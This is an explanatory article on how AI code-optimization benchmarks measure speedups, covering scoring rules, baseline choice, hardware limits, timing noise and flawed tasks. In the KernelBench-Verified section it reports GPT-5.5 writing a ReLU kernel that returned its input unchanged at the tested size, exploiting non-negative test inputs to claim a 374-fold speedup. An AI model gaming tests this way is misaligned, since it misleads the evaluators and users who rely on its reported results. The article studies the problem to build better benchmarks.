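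Ma and colleagues found that models do well on tasks where the expert achieved a small speedup but struggle where the expert achieved a large one. They report that over 68% of the expert's gains come from functions the model never edits, and that models often stop once they find any measurable speedup. The harmonic mean therefore gives the most weight to the kind of task models are worst at.

Input size also matters. In the earlier example of adding the numbers from 1 to N, increasing N tenfold would make both the expert's speedup and the penalty for a failed patch about ten times larger, even though the model would have missed the same idea.

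### Rescoring the same patches

Chen and colleagues tested how much these rules affect the rankings. They took the eight submissions that appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, which form 28 pairs. The two leaderboards rank 9 of these pairs differently.

To separate the effect of the scoring rule from that of the tasks, they kept the results for each task and changed only the rule. When they scored SWE-fficiency with GSO's kind of threshold, the number of disagreements with GSO fell from 9 to 6, and the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.45 to 0.76, where 1 means the same order. When they applied the harmonic mean to GSO's results, disagreements with the official SWE-fficiency ranking rose to 11 and the correlation fell to 0.24.

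The different tasks clearly contribute to the disagreements, as well as the scoring rule, because disagreements remain when both benchmarks use the same rule. The exact correlations are uncertain because there are only eight submissions. With a sample that small, a rank correlation has to be about 0.74 to be statistically significant.

Results for individual tasks show the harmonic mean's effect more directly. Ten tasks are 2% of SWE-fficiency, but each submission's worst ten account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum of reciprocal speedups used to compute its harmonic mean. The single worst task accounts for 6.3% to 33.6%.

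The 33.6% figure is for Claude Opus 4.5, whose ratio on one task was 0.00134. That task contributes 746, the reciprocal of the ratio, to a total of about 2,213. Matching the expert on this task alone would have raised the model's score from 0.225 to 0.34, and matching the expert on its ten worst tasks would have raised it to at least 0.54. Most of the apparent room for improvement therefore comes from a handful of tasks.

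The same arithmetic suggests that a single failed task could account for Claude Opus 4.5's entire lead over Claude Opus 4.6. Their scores of 0.225 and 0.155 correspond to sums of reciprocals about 993 apart, and moving one task from parity to the floor adds 999.

Chen and colleagues then limited how much damage one task can do. Beating the expert can lower a task's cost by at most 1, from 1 to nearly 0, so they allowed a bad result to raise it by at most 1 as well. This means a maximum cost of 2 and a floor value of 0.5. Six of the eight submissions changed rank and 8 of the 28 pairs switched order. Six of the submissions scored as follows:

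| Submission | Official score (floor 0.001) | Score with floor 0.5 | Median ratio | Tasks on which it beat the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 | 0.952 | 1.006 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 0.944 | 1.004 | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 0.904 | 0.986 | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.106 | 0.818 | 0.919 | 185 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.116 | 0.767 | 0.858 | 164 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 | 0.613 | 0.497 | 38 |

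Raising the floor moved Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.155 to 0.952 on the same patches. Its median task was already at parity, so the new score describes its typical result much better. In this table, ranking the models by their scores with the higher floor gives the same order as ranking them by their medians.

With a floor of 0.5, no score can be lower than 0.5, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.613 is close to the bottom of the scale and doesn't mean it does 61% as well as the experts. The floor also gives the same score to a patch at half the expert's speed and one at a thousandth of it. Chen and colleagues use it only to show how sensitive the ranking is and don't propose 0.5 as the right value.

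In the six-task example, raising the floor to 0.5 lifts model A's harmonic mean from 0.24 to 0.86, which puts it ahead of B. The two models tie at a floor of 0.28. The models' code provides no basis for deciding whether the floor should be above or below 0.28.

### How much the scores can vary

Ma and colleagues timed the same patches three times, and the scores changed by less than 1%, so timing noise has little effect on the total. But they didn't have the models attempt the tasks again. A second attempt could turn a near-floor failure into a success, or the reverse.

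The choice of tasks matters a lot too. Suppose someone bootstraps the score by drawing 498 tasks at random, with repeats allowed. Claude Opus 4.5's worst task would be missing from 37% of such draws, and its score would then be about 0.34 if the other tasks kept their average cost. The task would appear at least twice in 26% of draws, for a score of about 0.17 or less. This range is wider than the gap of 0.077 between first and fourth place in the April results. (A task that every model fails would change all of their scores together, so it would have less effect on the ranking.)

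The published scores have already shifted in this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.047 to 0.041 in the first version of Ma and colleagues' results, but trailed it by 0.024 to 0.116 in a later version. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score nearly tripled even though the shares of its patches that failed, slowed the code, sped it up or beat the expert were the same in both versions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no share changed by more than one percentage point.

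### The case for heavy penalties

Chen and colleagues think benchmarks should account for severe failures, and they call heavy penalties a reasonable choice. A company that applies a model's patches to many programs without checking them may care more about one disastrous slowdown than about a hundred small gains. Ma and colleagues want agents that can maintain code in the background while the team sleeps, and rare failures could go unnoticed in that setting.

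This argument applies well to GSO's use of the harmonic mean, because a speedup of 0.1 on one test means the patch really made something ten times slower, and users would be right to complain.

It works less well for SWE-fficiency, where most of the heavy penalties probably have another cause. A failed patch counts as unchanged code, so a ratio near the floor usually means the expert found a huge speedup and the model didn't. Only 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's patches passed the tests but slowed the program down. A user whose tests caught the failed patches would keep the old program, which is disappointing but not disastrous.

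A better defense of SWE-fficiency's rule is that users complain about programs that could run 1,000 times faster, and finding the fix for one may be worth more than dozens of 10% improvements. Someone who wants to know whether a model can find rare, very large gains has good reason to give them extra weight. But a weight of 1,000 is hard to justify when it depends so much on the chosen inputs. A separate score for tasks with large expert speedups would measure this ability more clearly.

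### Counting a failure as no change

METR penalized failures much less in its reanalysis of KernelBench, where a task without a faster kernel counted as a speedup of 1. The reasoning is that users can keep the PyTorch code if the new kernel is wrong or slower.

Like METR's rule, SWE-fficiency treats a failed patch as unchanged code, but it then divides by the expert's speedup. If the expert made a program 1,000 times faster and the model failed, METR's rule would give the model 1, while SWE-fficiency's gives it 0.001. METR's rule also does not penalize a patch that works but slows the program down, whereas SWE-fficiency gives such a patch a lower ratio than one that fails the tests, unless both are at the floor.

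METR's approach suits someone who tests every candidate and keeps the old code when in doubt. It is a poor measure of reliability, since a model that breaks half of the programs gets the same score as one that leaves that half unchanged. It can also turn timing noise into apparent progress. If a set of patches has no real effect, but half measure 5% faster and half 5% slower, counting the slower ones as 1 produces an average speedup of about 1.025.

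AlgoTune, which Press, Amos and colleagues released in 2025, takes the harmonic mean of the model's speedups without dividing them by an expert's. According to Epoch AI, it has 154 tasks from mathematics, physics, computer science and machine learning, such as compressing files and encrypting data. The model edits, runs and profiles its code within a fixed budget, and the benchmark keeps the fastest correct version. The baseline is an implementation from a popular library such as SciPy, and a score of 1.0 means no improvement over it.

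This score mainly rewards speeding up many tasks. If a model makes one task 1,000 times faster and leaves the other 153 unchanged, it scores 1.007. If it makes half of the tasks 10 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, it scores 1.82, and even infinite speedups on that half would only bring it to 2. More generally, if a share u of the tasks shows no improvement, the score can't exceed 1/u. A plateau near 2 could mean that models can't speed up half of the tasks but are still making the others much faster.

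Fleming and Wallace's objection also applies to the harmonic mean, which can rank models differently depending on the reference. Suppose an expert makes one program 100 times faster and another twice as fast. Model P gets speedups of 50 and 1, while model Q gets 10 and 2. Q has the higher harmonic mean of plain speedups, 3.3 to 2.0. If each speedup is first divided by the expert's, P has the higher harmonic mean, 0.50 to 0.18. P has the higher geometric mean in both cases.

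Stanford AIMS Lab's *AlgoTune* page drops the average and converts each result into a pass or a fail. A speedup of 1.0 or more passes, and a lower speedup or a missing result fails. This makes the data easier to use with item response theory. But a program that only matches the reference's speed gets the same pass as one that is 100 times faster, so the conversion removes most of what AlgoTune was built to measure.

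### Current SWE-fficiency scores

In the April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.5 leads with a score of 0.225, followed by GPT-5 with 0.157, Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.155 and GPT-5.2 with 0.148.

The site LLM Stats lists a score of 0.348 for MiniMax M3 on Ma and colleagues' benchmark. MiniMax, the Chinese company that released this open-weight model in June, ran the test with Claude Code as the scaffold. It allowed two hours per task and gave the model one processor core and 2 GB of memory. The official setup uses OpenHands, with a limit of three hours, four virtual cores and 16 GB. M3's score isn't directly comparable with scores from the official setup, and the differences in setup could have helped or hurt M3.

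It's also unclear from the 0.348 score how M3 performs on a typical task. Its code might take about three times as long as the expert's on every workload, or it might match the expert on almost all of them and fail badly on one. Both would give nearly the same score.

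## What the code is compared with

Speedup is a ratio of two runtimes, so a slow baseline raises it just as well as fast new code does. Suppose a model writes a kernel that takes 2 milliseconds. The result depends on which other runtime the benchmark divides by 2:

| Compared with | Runtime | Result | What a result of 1 would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PyTorch code | 8 ms | 4 | As fast as code written for readability |
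| The same code after PyTorch's compiler | 4 ms | 2 | As fast as a free automatic tool |
| The kernel that companies run | 2.2 ms | 1.1 | No reason to switch |
| An expert's best version | 1.6 ms | 0.8 | Parity with a specialist |
| The hardware limit | 1 ms | 0.5 | Nothing left to gain on this chip |

All five results are correct. The same kernel can be four times faster than a baseline and still run at half the possible speed, so a speedup means little unless the reader knows what the kernel was compared with.

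### Unoptimized code

The easiest baseline to get is code written to be readable. KernelBench uses PyTorch in its standard mode, which runs one operation at a time and writes each intermediate result to memory. One of its tasks is GELU, a smooth function used inside neural networks, and the PyTorch version takes seven operations. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that does all seven in one pass over the data and runs 8.5 times as fast.

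That gain is real, but merging steps is a routine optimization, and the speedup is large mainly because the original code was wasteful. A baseline like this is informative while models often fail to beat it. Once they usually succeed, the size of the speedup reflects the old code's inefficiency more than the model's skill.

### A faster setting for the same baseline

Even "plain PyTorch" can be run with different settings. KernelBench's original baseline leaves off a mode called TF32, which lets PyTorch multiply matrices of ordinary 32-bit numbers on Tensor Cores, the special matrix-multiplication units in modern NVIDIA GPUs. Turning TF32 on takes one line of code. It rounds the numbers going into each multiplication and can make large multiplications up to eight times faster, with little effect on a neural network's accuracy.

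Zhang and colleagues retested KernelBench with TF32 enabled in the baseline. KernelBench draws its test inputs from between 0 and 1, so they also added hidden correctness tests with the same inputs tripled, divided by 100 or made negative. They counted a kernel that failed any of these tests as incorrect and left it out of the average speedup. Seven models each wrote five kernels per problem, without feedback, and each model was scored on its fastest correct kernel.

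GPT-5.5 had the highest geometric mean speedup, at 1.43 under the original rules and 0.88 under the new ones. The other six models scored between 0.47 and 0.80 under the new rules.

The hidden tests had most of their effect on single operations, where they lowered GPT-5.5's mean from 1.37 to 1.17. The TF32 baseline then lowered it to 0.90. On short sequences of operations, the TF32 baseline lowered the mean from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85. Zhang and colleagues don't give the split for all tasks together. For these two groups combined, the TF32 baseline accounts for about four fifths of the fall, measured on a logarithmic scale so that successive percentage drops add up.

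This pattern makes sense because TF32 speeds up only matrix multiplications and convolutions, which take up most of the time in the longer tasks. The hidden tests mostly caught shortcuts on simple operations. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, but GPT-5.5's kernel returned the input unchanged whenever it had the exact size used in the test. This passed because the test inputs were never negative, and it gave a speedup of 374. One such result raises the geometric mean of 100 tasks by about 6%.

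GPT-5.5's kernels were faster than the new PyTorch baseline on 53% of the problems, but the slower kernels brought the mean speedup down to 0.88. A user who timed each kernel and kept PyTorch wherever it was faster would still have faster code overall than with PyTorch alone.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction penalizes models whose kernels leave matrix multiplications to NVIDIA's library. These kernels can lose to the corrected baseline simply because they call the library in its slower mode. Zhang and colleagues consider this realistic, since a practitioner would have turned on the faster mode. Someone who needs full 32-bit precision can't use that mode, so the original baseline is the right one for them, as long as the model's kernel also keeps full precision.

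A further experiment supports the view that the baseline caused most of the drop. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in BF16, a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default. GPT-5.5's mean on short sequences was 1.63, compared with 0.85 in 32-bit arithmetic with TF32. So the model can beat a baseline that already uses Tensor Cores. However, Zhang and colleagues also prompted the models to optimize for BF16, which may also have helped.

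### Compiled code

PyTorch's compiler merges operations automatically, so a speedup of 1 over compiled code means the model matched a tool anyone can switch on. Compiled code is usually a harder baseline for programs with many steps, but it can be easier for single operations because it has some overhead. In the original KernelBench results, by Ouyang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 beat standard PyTorch on 12% of single operations and compiled PyTorch on 38%. On whole networks, OpenAI's o1 beat standard PyTorch on 12% of tasks and compiled PyTorch on 4%. A strict benchmark would use whichever version is faster on each task.

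Zhang and colleagues kept the uncompiled version because the compiler fails on some programs and because they wanted to correct the existing test instead of replacing it. They expect a compiled baseline would have lowered the models' results further on the longer tasks.

Agents that revise their kernels do better than models that answer once. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* describes a multi-agent system (unrelated to METR's scaffold of the same name) that was faster than compiled PyTorch on 65 of KernelBench's 100 single operations, with an average speedup of 1.56. Its kernels reached 89% of the hardware limit. If these results hold, compiled PyTorch is no longer very hard to beat on simple tasks. But Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *FastKernels* that they couldn't reproduce the system's results in their own setup.

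### Production code

Companies that serve AI models to users generally run specialized software such as vLLM instead of either version of PyTorch's own kernels. The developers of this software have tuned the important kernels by hand. Oliaro and colleagues built FastKernels to compare AI-written kernels with this kind of code. The benchmark has 384 tasks from 47 types of model, including language models, image generators and robot controllers. A speedup of 1 means that the AI-written kernel is only as fast as the code a company would already be using, so the company would gain nothing by switching to it.

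Oliaro and colleagues gave five agents 132 kernels to optimize on NVIDIA's B200 GPU. The agents worked for a total of 6,900 hours. When each kernel ran by itself, four of the five agents achieved geometric mean speedups between 1.6 and 6.6, depending on the agent and the size of the task. They then installed the successful kernels in 11 complete models and removed any that broke a model. The average speedup of the complete models was between 0.96 and 1.25.

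Part of this difference arises because a kernel accounts for only a share of a model's runtime. If a kernel takes up 10% of the runtime and becomes 6.6 times faster, the whole model becomes only 1.09 times faster. The largest gains came where the new kernels made up most of the runtime, as in the object detector YOLOv10, which became 2.2 times faster. Language models stayed within 6% of their production speed.

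Many kernels also didn't work outside the isolated test. Only 22 of the 110 installations ran correctly without changes. Some kernels crashed on input sizes that the test didn't include, and others conflicted with the compiler.

These failures also changed the ranking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, matched or beat another agent, KDA, at every level when kernels were tested in isolation. In complete models, Claude Code's kernels worked in 6 of 11 and KDA's in all 11. FastKernels multiplies speedup by correctness and by the share of models that work, which gave KDA 1.11 and Claude Code 0.35. Among the models that worked, the two were about equally fast, with speedups of 1.13 for KDA and 1.09 for Claude Code. Both agents used the same Claude model, but KDA added a planning step and a reviewer.

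"Production code" also varies a lot in quality. Thousands of companies depend on the kernels for popular language models, so engineers have optimized them heavily. For YOLOv10, the reference is the code its creators released, and one agent made the model's main component 30 times faster in isolation. Averaging results across both kinds of model combines tests of very different difficulty.

Production code also improves. Oliaro and colleagues measured 13 models with the March 2026 and July 2026 versions of vLLM. With the later version, the median model processed 3% more work per second on the older H200 GPU and 7% more on the B200. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became 2.8 times faster on the B200, whose support for new number formats was still maturing. If an agent had written code in March that doubled that model's speed, its code would have been about 30% slower than the standard software by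 July. One large model became 13% to 17% slower.

FastKernels fixes the software versions for each release and measures how much the baselines' speed changes with newer versions. Dividing an old speedup by that change gives an estimate of what the speedup would be today. If the baseline speed for any family of models changes by more than 10%, Oliaro and colleagues prepare a new release with updated baselines. Their measurements imply that they would need a release at least every four months, which is a lot of upkeep for a benchmark.

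### An expert's patch

In GSO and SWE-fficiency, a speedup ratio of 1 means matching the speedup from one developer's past change, so this target is known to be achievable if the original measurement was accurate.

Developers rarely look for the fastest possible version. They stop when the program is fast enough for users, and they may reject a faster change because it is hard to maintain. A model that scores 1 has therefore matched a speed that was good enough for a project at the time. This target stops being informative once systems reach it on most tasks, and the pooled submissions to SWE-fficiency had already reached it on 86% of the valid tasks.

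AI systems can outperform even specialists' most careful work. *ForgeKernel* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system with highly tuned kernels, some from expert libraries such as FlashAttention-4 and some from other AI systems. The system matched or beat them in 25 of 29 tests and was 10% faster on average. These figures use the best run for each test, so a typical run may do worse. Still, this is a big change since 2025, when METR's agents couldn't adapt FlashAttention 2 to new constraints.

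ForgeKernel also shows how to replace a target that models have reached. It uses its best kernel so far as the reference for the next attempt, and repeats this until the gain is too small to distinguish from timing noise or the budget runs out.

### A ladder of solutions

EvalPerf, by Liu and colleagues, compares code with many reference solutions of different speeds, because a single reference leaves a large gap between slow and expert code. They sampled correct programs from a range of language models and sorted them into groups with clearly different performance. A new program's score is the share of these samples that it matches or beats.

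Suppose there are ten samples: five slow, three medium and two fast. A program that performs like the medium group scores 80%, because eight samples are no faster than it is. Liu and colleagues also calculate a version that counts each group equally. The same program scores 67% in that version, because it is at least as fast as two of the three groups. The first score depends on how often models write slow programs, while the second depends only on the number of distinct levels.

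The groups often correspond to different ideas, such as a loop and a formula that replaces it. A model therefore gets credit for finding a better method, but not for a 1% difference that could be noise. The credit is the same whether the formula is 100 or 100,000 times faster, which avoids the effect that input size has on average speedups.

A score of 100% means that the program performs as well as the fastest group of samples, and performing better doesn't raise the score. Since the samples came from models available in 2024, newer models can score 100% without writing especially fast code. Adding faster samples would make it possible to distinguish between faster programs, but it would also lower the scores of unchanged older programs.

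### A person working to a time limit

Comparisons with people are closer to what many readers want to know, but they depend heavily on how much time the people get. Tristan Hume, an engineer at Anthropic, gives an example in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026). Since early 2024, applicants for the company's performance engineering jobs had taken a test that asked them to speed up a program for a simulated chip. The simulator counts clock cycles exactly, so there is no timing noise.

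Applicants originally had four hours for the test. Claude Opus 4 did better than most of them in the same time, so Hume shortened the test to two hours and gave applicants faster code to start from, roughly where the model had stopped making progress. Then Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best applicants within two hours, and Hume could no longer use the test to tell a strong applicant from someone who had handed the work to the model. He replaced it with unusual puzzles that use a tiny instruction set, because models have been trained on little code like that.

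In an ordinary session, Claude Opus 4.5 reduced the program in Anthropic's two-hour test for job applicants to 1,790 cycles, about matching the best human result in two hours. The test's starting code takes 18,532 cycles, so this is a 10-fold speedup. Anthropic later published a version whose starting code takes 147,734 cycles, and the same result would be an 83-fold speedup over that code. Comparing the result with the best applicant's avoids this dependence on the starting code, since both are cycle counts for the same task.

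But parity at two hours doesn't imply parity at longer times. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1,487 cycles after 11.5 hours, and at the time of Hume's account, people with unlimited time could still do better than any model. Once models match the best people at one time limit, a human reference is no longer informative at that limit, but it may still be useful at a longer one. It is hard to find experts who will spend that long. Kernel contests are one source, and Oliaro and colleagues mention one that gave teams 13 weeks to optimize five kernels.

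### The hardware limit

Each comparison so far is with code that someone could improve. A chip's hardware limit stays the same, because it depends only on the computation and the chip's specifications. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, calculate it as

$$T_{\text{limit}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{peak arithmetic rate}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

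The formula takes the larger of the two times instead of their sum because a GPU can fetch data while it calculates.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* works through an example in which an NVIDIA H100 multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 BF16 matrices. Each of the 4,096² numbers in the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions to compute, for a total of 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. The chip's peak rate is about 990 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.

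The GPU also has to read both matrices and write the result. Each number takes 2 bytes, which makes about 96 MB in total. At 3.35 TB per second, that takes 0.029 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes longer, 0.138 milliseconds, so that is the limit. A kernel that takes 0.2 milliseconds runs at 69% of the limit and could become at most 1.45 times faster. Making it use less memory bandwidth probably wouldn't help much.

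*KernelBench-Hard* (Arledge, 2026) labels each problem by whether arithmetic or memory is the bottleneck. It scores agents by the share of the chip's peak rate that their kernels achieve, averaged over several input sizes with a geometric mean. The first version had seven problems on one GPU, and a later one has six problems on three GPUs. Arledge's funding proposal explains that the benchmark avoids a PyTorch baseline because a slow reference can make a weak kernel look good.

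SOL-ExecBench, from NVIDIA, has 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. Its score combines the hardware limit with a baseline:

$$S = \frac{T_{\text{baseline}} - T_{\text{limit}}}{(T_{\text{kernel}} - T_{\text{limit}}) + (T_{\text{baseline}} - T_{\text{limit}})}$$

A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one at the hardware limit scores 1. If the limit is 1 millisecond and the baseline takes 3, a kernel that takes 2 scores 2/(1 + 2), or 0.67. Incorrect kernels score 0, and the benchmark's overall score is the ordinary average of the kernels' scores.

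Lin and colleagues tested the idea by having AI agents optimize all 235 problems. The speedups over PyTorch had almost no correlation with how close the kernels came to the hardware limit (the correlation coefficient was 0.10 on logarithmic scales). Some kernels were 10 times faster than PyTorch but still more than 10 times slower than the limit.

SOL-ExecBench's score can also hide how much faster a kernel could become, unless the baseline is already good. If the baseline takes 100 milliseconds, the kernel takes 10 and the limit is 1, the kernel scores 0.92, although it could still become 10 times faster. Arledge's kind of score would be 0.10.

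Lin and colleagues plan to improve the baseline over time. With PyTorch as the baseline, the agents' kernels had a median score of 0.732, meaning they had closed about 63% of the gap to the limit. Lin and colleagues then adopted these kernels as the new baseline, so the same code now scores 0.5 by definition, although the limit is unchanged. In *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, a later team from Cursor and NVIDIA (Wilson Lin, Modi and colleagues) beat the baselines for 235 kernels by an average of 38% in three weeks, so another update may already be due.

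A common objection is that nobody can reach the limit, so a low score exaggerates the room for improvement. Real chips slow down when they get hot or draw too much power, and they can't always keep the data they need close to the arithmetic units. The problem is much worse for small tasks. Multiplying two matrices with 256 rows and columns would take about 0.1 microseconds on an H100 by the same formula, but just starting a kernel takes a few microseconds, so even a perfect kernel would score less than 10%.

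The objection is right about how to read a single score. If the best achievable kernel runs at 60% of the limit, a kernel at 30% can become at most twice as fast, though a reader might infer from its score that it could become more than three times as fast. The objection matters less when comparing models, because they all face the same limit. Arledge's remedy is to put a hand-written expert kernel on the same scale where one is available. If the expert kernel reaches 60%, a reader can see how much of the gap between a model's kernel and the limit can probably be closed.

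The calculated limit can also be too slow. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes working it out by hand as error-prone, and SOL-ExecBench uses that paper's software to derive it from the PyTorch code. The software uses only the sizes of the inputs, so it can miss shortcuts that depend on their values. For example, KernelBench's task with a diagonal matrix has a limit of 0.138 milliseconds when treated as a full multiplication of the size above. A kernel that just scales each row only has to read and write one matrix, which takes about 0.02 milliseconds, so it could legitimately run about seven times faster than the limit. Lin and colleagues therefore treat any result faster than the limit as a reason to check both the calculation and the kernel, since it could also be a sign of cheating.

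## Whether a measured speedup is real

A kernel that seems to beat the hardware limit is suspicious, but most false speedups are less obvious. Noisy timing measurements can make a patch look faster than it is. A poorly designed task can hide a real speedup or reward code that does nothing useful, and models sometimes write code that exploits flaws in the test.

### Replaying 740 expert patches

If a benchmark's timings are reliable, the expert's patch should beat the old code on any ordinary machine. Chen and colleagues tested this in the first experiment of their audit by running all 740 expert patches from GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. The machines had the same amount of memory and number of virtual cores, but two had Intel processors and two had AMD, from generations that Google Cloud introduced between 2019 and 2025.

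Chen and colleagues first checked whether the patch was faster than the old code in all 12 replays, then whether it also met the rule the benchmark's builders had used to accept the task. GSO requires a speedup of at least 1.2× on each selected test, or 1.1× for tasks with few tests. SWE-Perf requires a statistically supported runtime reduction of more than 5%. SWE-fficiency requires a reduction of more than twice the standard deviation of the new runtime.

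| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert patches | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Gave a usable result in every replay | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Faster than the old code in every replay | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Met the benchmark's own rule in every replay | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in runtime | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Median spread between replays (standard deviation) | 3.81 points | 1.41 points | 2.41 points |

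Six patches didn't run properly everywhere, for reasons such as a missing data file or a processor instruction that not every machine supports. The other failures came from the timings.

A patch with a 95% chance of meeting GSO's rule in each replay would meet it in all 12 only 54% of the time, if the replays were independent. The rule is especially easy to miss because one test below the limit fails the whole task. Fifty-two of GSO's expert patches beat the old code every time but missed the rule at least once. Those are real optimizations, although the size of the speedup depends on the machine. The 39 valid tasks therefore have the most dependable targets, but many of the other 63 can still show whether a model made the code faster.

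SWE-Perf's speedups are much less reliable. About two thirds of its expert patches failed at least once to beat the old code, so on most of its tasks it is uncertain whether the patch makes the code faster at all.

### SWE-Perf's small signal

The typical speedup in SWE-Perf was too small to measure. Unusually noisy timings can't explain its failures, because it had the smallest spread between replays. GSO's median change in runtime is about 14 times its median spread, so noise is very unlikely to make a patch look slower than the old code. For SWE-Perf, the spread is more than 40 times the median change. Even with timings ten times more precise, the spread would still be about four times as large as the typical change.

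These figures aren't perfectly comparable. Chen and colleagues used plain speedups for GSO and SWE-fficiency. For SWE-Perf, they used the benchmark's own conservative measure, which He and colleagues calculate from repeated timings of each unit test with the old and new code. They reduce the old runtimes by 1%, 2% and so on until the new code is no longer significantly faster, then credit the patch with the last reduction at which it still was. If a test takes about 100 milliseconds with the old code and 90 with the new, the patch might get credit for 7% instead of 10%.

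This cautious measure can't fall below zero, and it counts a small, uncertain gain as zero. SWE-Perf's raw savings may therefore be somewhat larger than 0.03%, and the noise in its raw timings may be larger than 1.41 points. But SWE-Perf uses this measure for its scores, so a gain counted as zero can't raise them.

When He and colleagues built the benchmark, every test showed a saving of more than 5%. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why so little of that saving remained. The tests are ordinary unit tests that may hardly use the optimized code, and a minimum gain of 5%, which is only 14 milliseconds for the average test, leaves little margin for noise.

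Selection probably made this worse. He and colleagues searched many test results for large savings, which finds lucky measurements as well as real improvements. In the data library xarray, each version of the code has more than 220,000 tests on average. If one in 100,000 tests with no real speedup passed the filters by chance, there would still be about two false discoveries per code change. He and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only tests that run the changed code and by timing the candidates again, but the replay results suggest that many lucky measurements remained.

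The expert's score may therefore be too high. In He and colleagues' results, the expert patches saved 10.85% of the runtime on average. The best system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands, saved 2.26%. When ten models received the relevant files directly, they saved between 0.41% and 1.76%. The experts' patches were included in the benchmark because they measured well, but the models' patches weren't selected this way. This selection probably explains some of the gap between 2.26% and 10.85%, and a model can't close that part by writing better code.

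Running each test more often makes the timings on one machine more precise, but it doesn't show whether a patch that helps on that machine's processor also helps on another. A better remedy is a workload that spends more of its time in the optimized function, because the patch then saves a larger share of the runtime.

### Counting instructions instead of seconds

Another approach is to count the instructions that the processor executes instead of measuring runtime, as EvalPerf does. *COFFE* (Peng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared the variation in the two measures. It ran the solutions to problems from four programming benchmarks 12 times each and dropped the highest and lowest results. In the remaining results, runtimes varied by 2.37% to 5.65%, depending on the benchmark, while instruction counts varied by 0.003% to 0.005%.

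The COFFE benchmark has 756 problems. Its metric, efficient@k, works like pass@k but counts a program only if it is correct and executes fewer instructions than the best known solution. Instruction counts have so little noise that even a 1% difference is easy to detect.

The weakness of this method is visible in the formula that Peng and colleagues use to justify it:

$$\text{processor time} = \text{instructions} \times \text{cycles per instruction} \times \text{time per cycle}$$

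The time per cycle is mostly a property of the machine. The number of cycles per instruction also depends on the program, although they treat both as properties of the machine. A processor may finish several simple instructions in one cycle and then wait hundreds of cycles for data from main memory.

Suppose program A executes 1 billion instructions at 0.5 cycles each, and program B executes 800 million at 2 cycles each because it keeps waiting for memory. On a 3 GHz processor, A takes about 0.17 seconds and B takes about 0.53. B executes 20% fewer instructions, so it scores better on COFFE's metric, but it takes more than three times as long.

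Peng and colleagues report correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 between instruction counts and runtimes, but these are limited evidence against such cases. Two of the four benchmarks have just one solution per problem, so the correlation there only shows that problems needing more instructions take longer. It doesn't show whether the count correctly ranks two solutions to the same problem, which the metric has to do. All the measurements also came from one Intel server.

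Instruction counts are best suited to short, single-threaded programs that differ mainly in their algorithm. They miss most of the benefit of splitting work across processor cores, because four cores that each do a quarter of the work execute about as many instructions in total as one core doing all of it. They also miss most improvements in memory layout, and a count of processor instructions excludes work done on a GPU. Much of the optimization in GSO, SWE-fficiency and KernelBench falls into these categories, so those benchmarks still need to measure running time.

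### Tasks that can't show a speedup

Precise timing doesn't help if the task itself is poor. When METR reanalyzed KernelBench, it filtered out 45 of the 250 tasks. (Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, whose members develop KernelBench, puts the number at 43.)

Some of the removed tasks had outputs between −0.01 and 0.01. KernelBench accepted any output within 0.01 of the correct one, so a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed. Other tasks had outputs that barely depended on the input. One type applied softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and then took the average. The average of n shares is always 1/n, so the correct answer is the same for every input and a model can skip the calculation.

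METR also removed tasks whose outputs were nearly uniform, since these are unrealistically easy to speed up. It repaired some others by changing the weights or the input distribution.

Skipping a calculation whose result is constant is a good optimization, but it is weak evidence that a model can write fast kernels, because real neural networks rarely contain operations that have no effect.

The Stanford lab repaired tasks where it could instead of removing them. It kept some tasks that METR had flagged if they reflected normal use or tested an interesting edge case. In its second group of tasks, it rearranged sequences of operations that cancelled each other out.

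KernelBench v0.1 mainly made the tasks larger. Dozens of the original tasks finished within microseconds on an H100 GPU, which meant that much of the measured time was launch overhead, the fixed cost of starting a kernel. Version 0.1 adjusted the input sizes in the first two groups of tasks to bring their runtimes to between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The ReLU task's runtime, for example, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

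The effect on speedups can be large. If launching a kernel takes 5 microseconds, the actual work in the original ReLU task takes 8 of the 13 microseconds. A kernel that does this work twice as fast takes 5 + 4 = 9 microseconds, a speedup of only 1.44. In the larger task, the same improvement gives a speedup of almost exactly 2.

Small inputs can be realistic, since some programs do run many tiny kernels. Launch overhead slows those programs, and a model can reduce it by merging several kernels into one. But a benchmark meant to measure the quality of a single kernel needs inputs large enough that a better kernel runs measurably faster.

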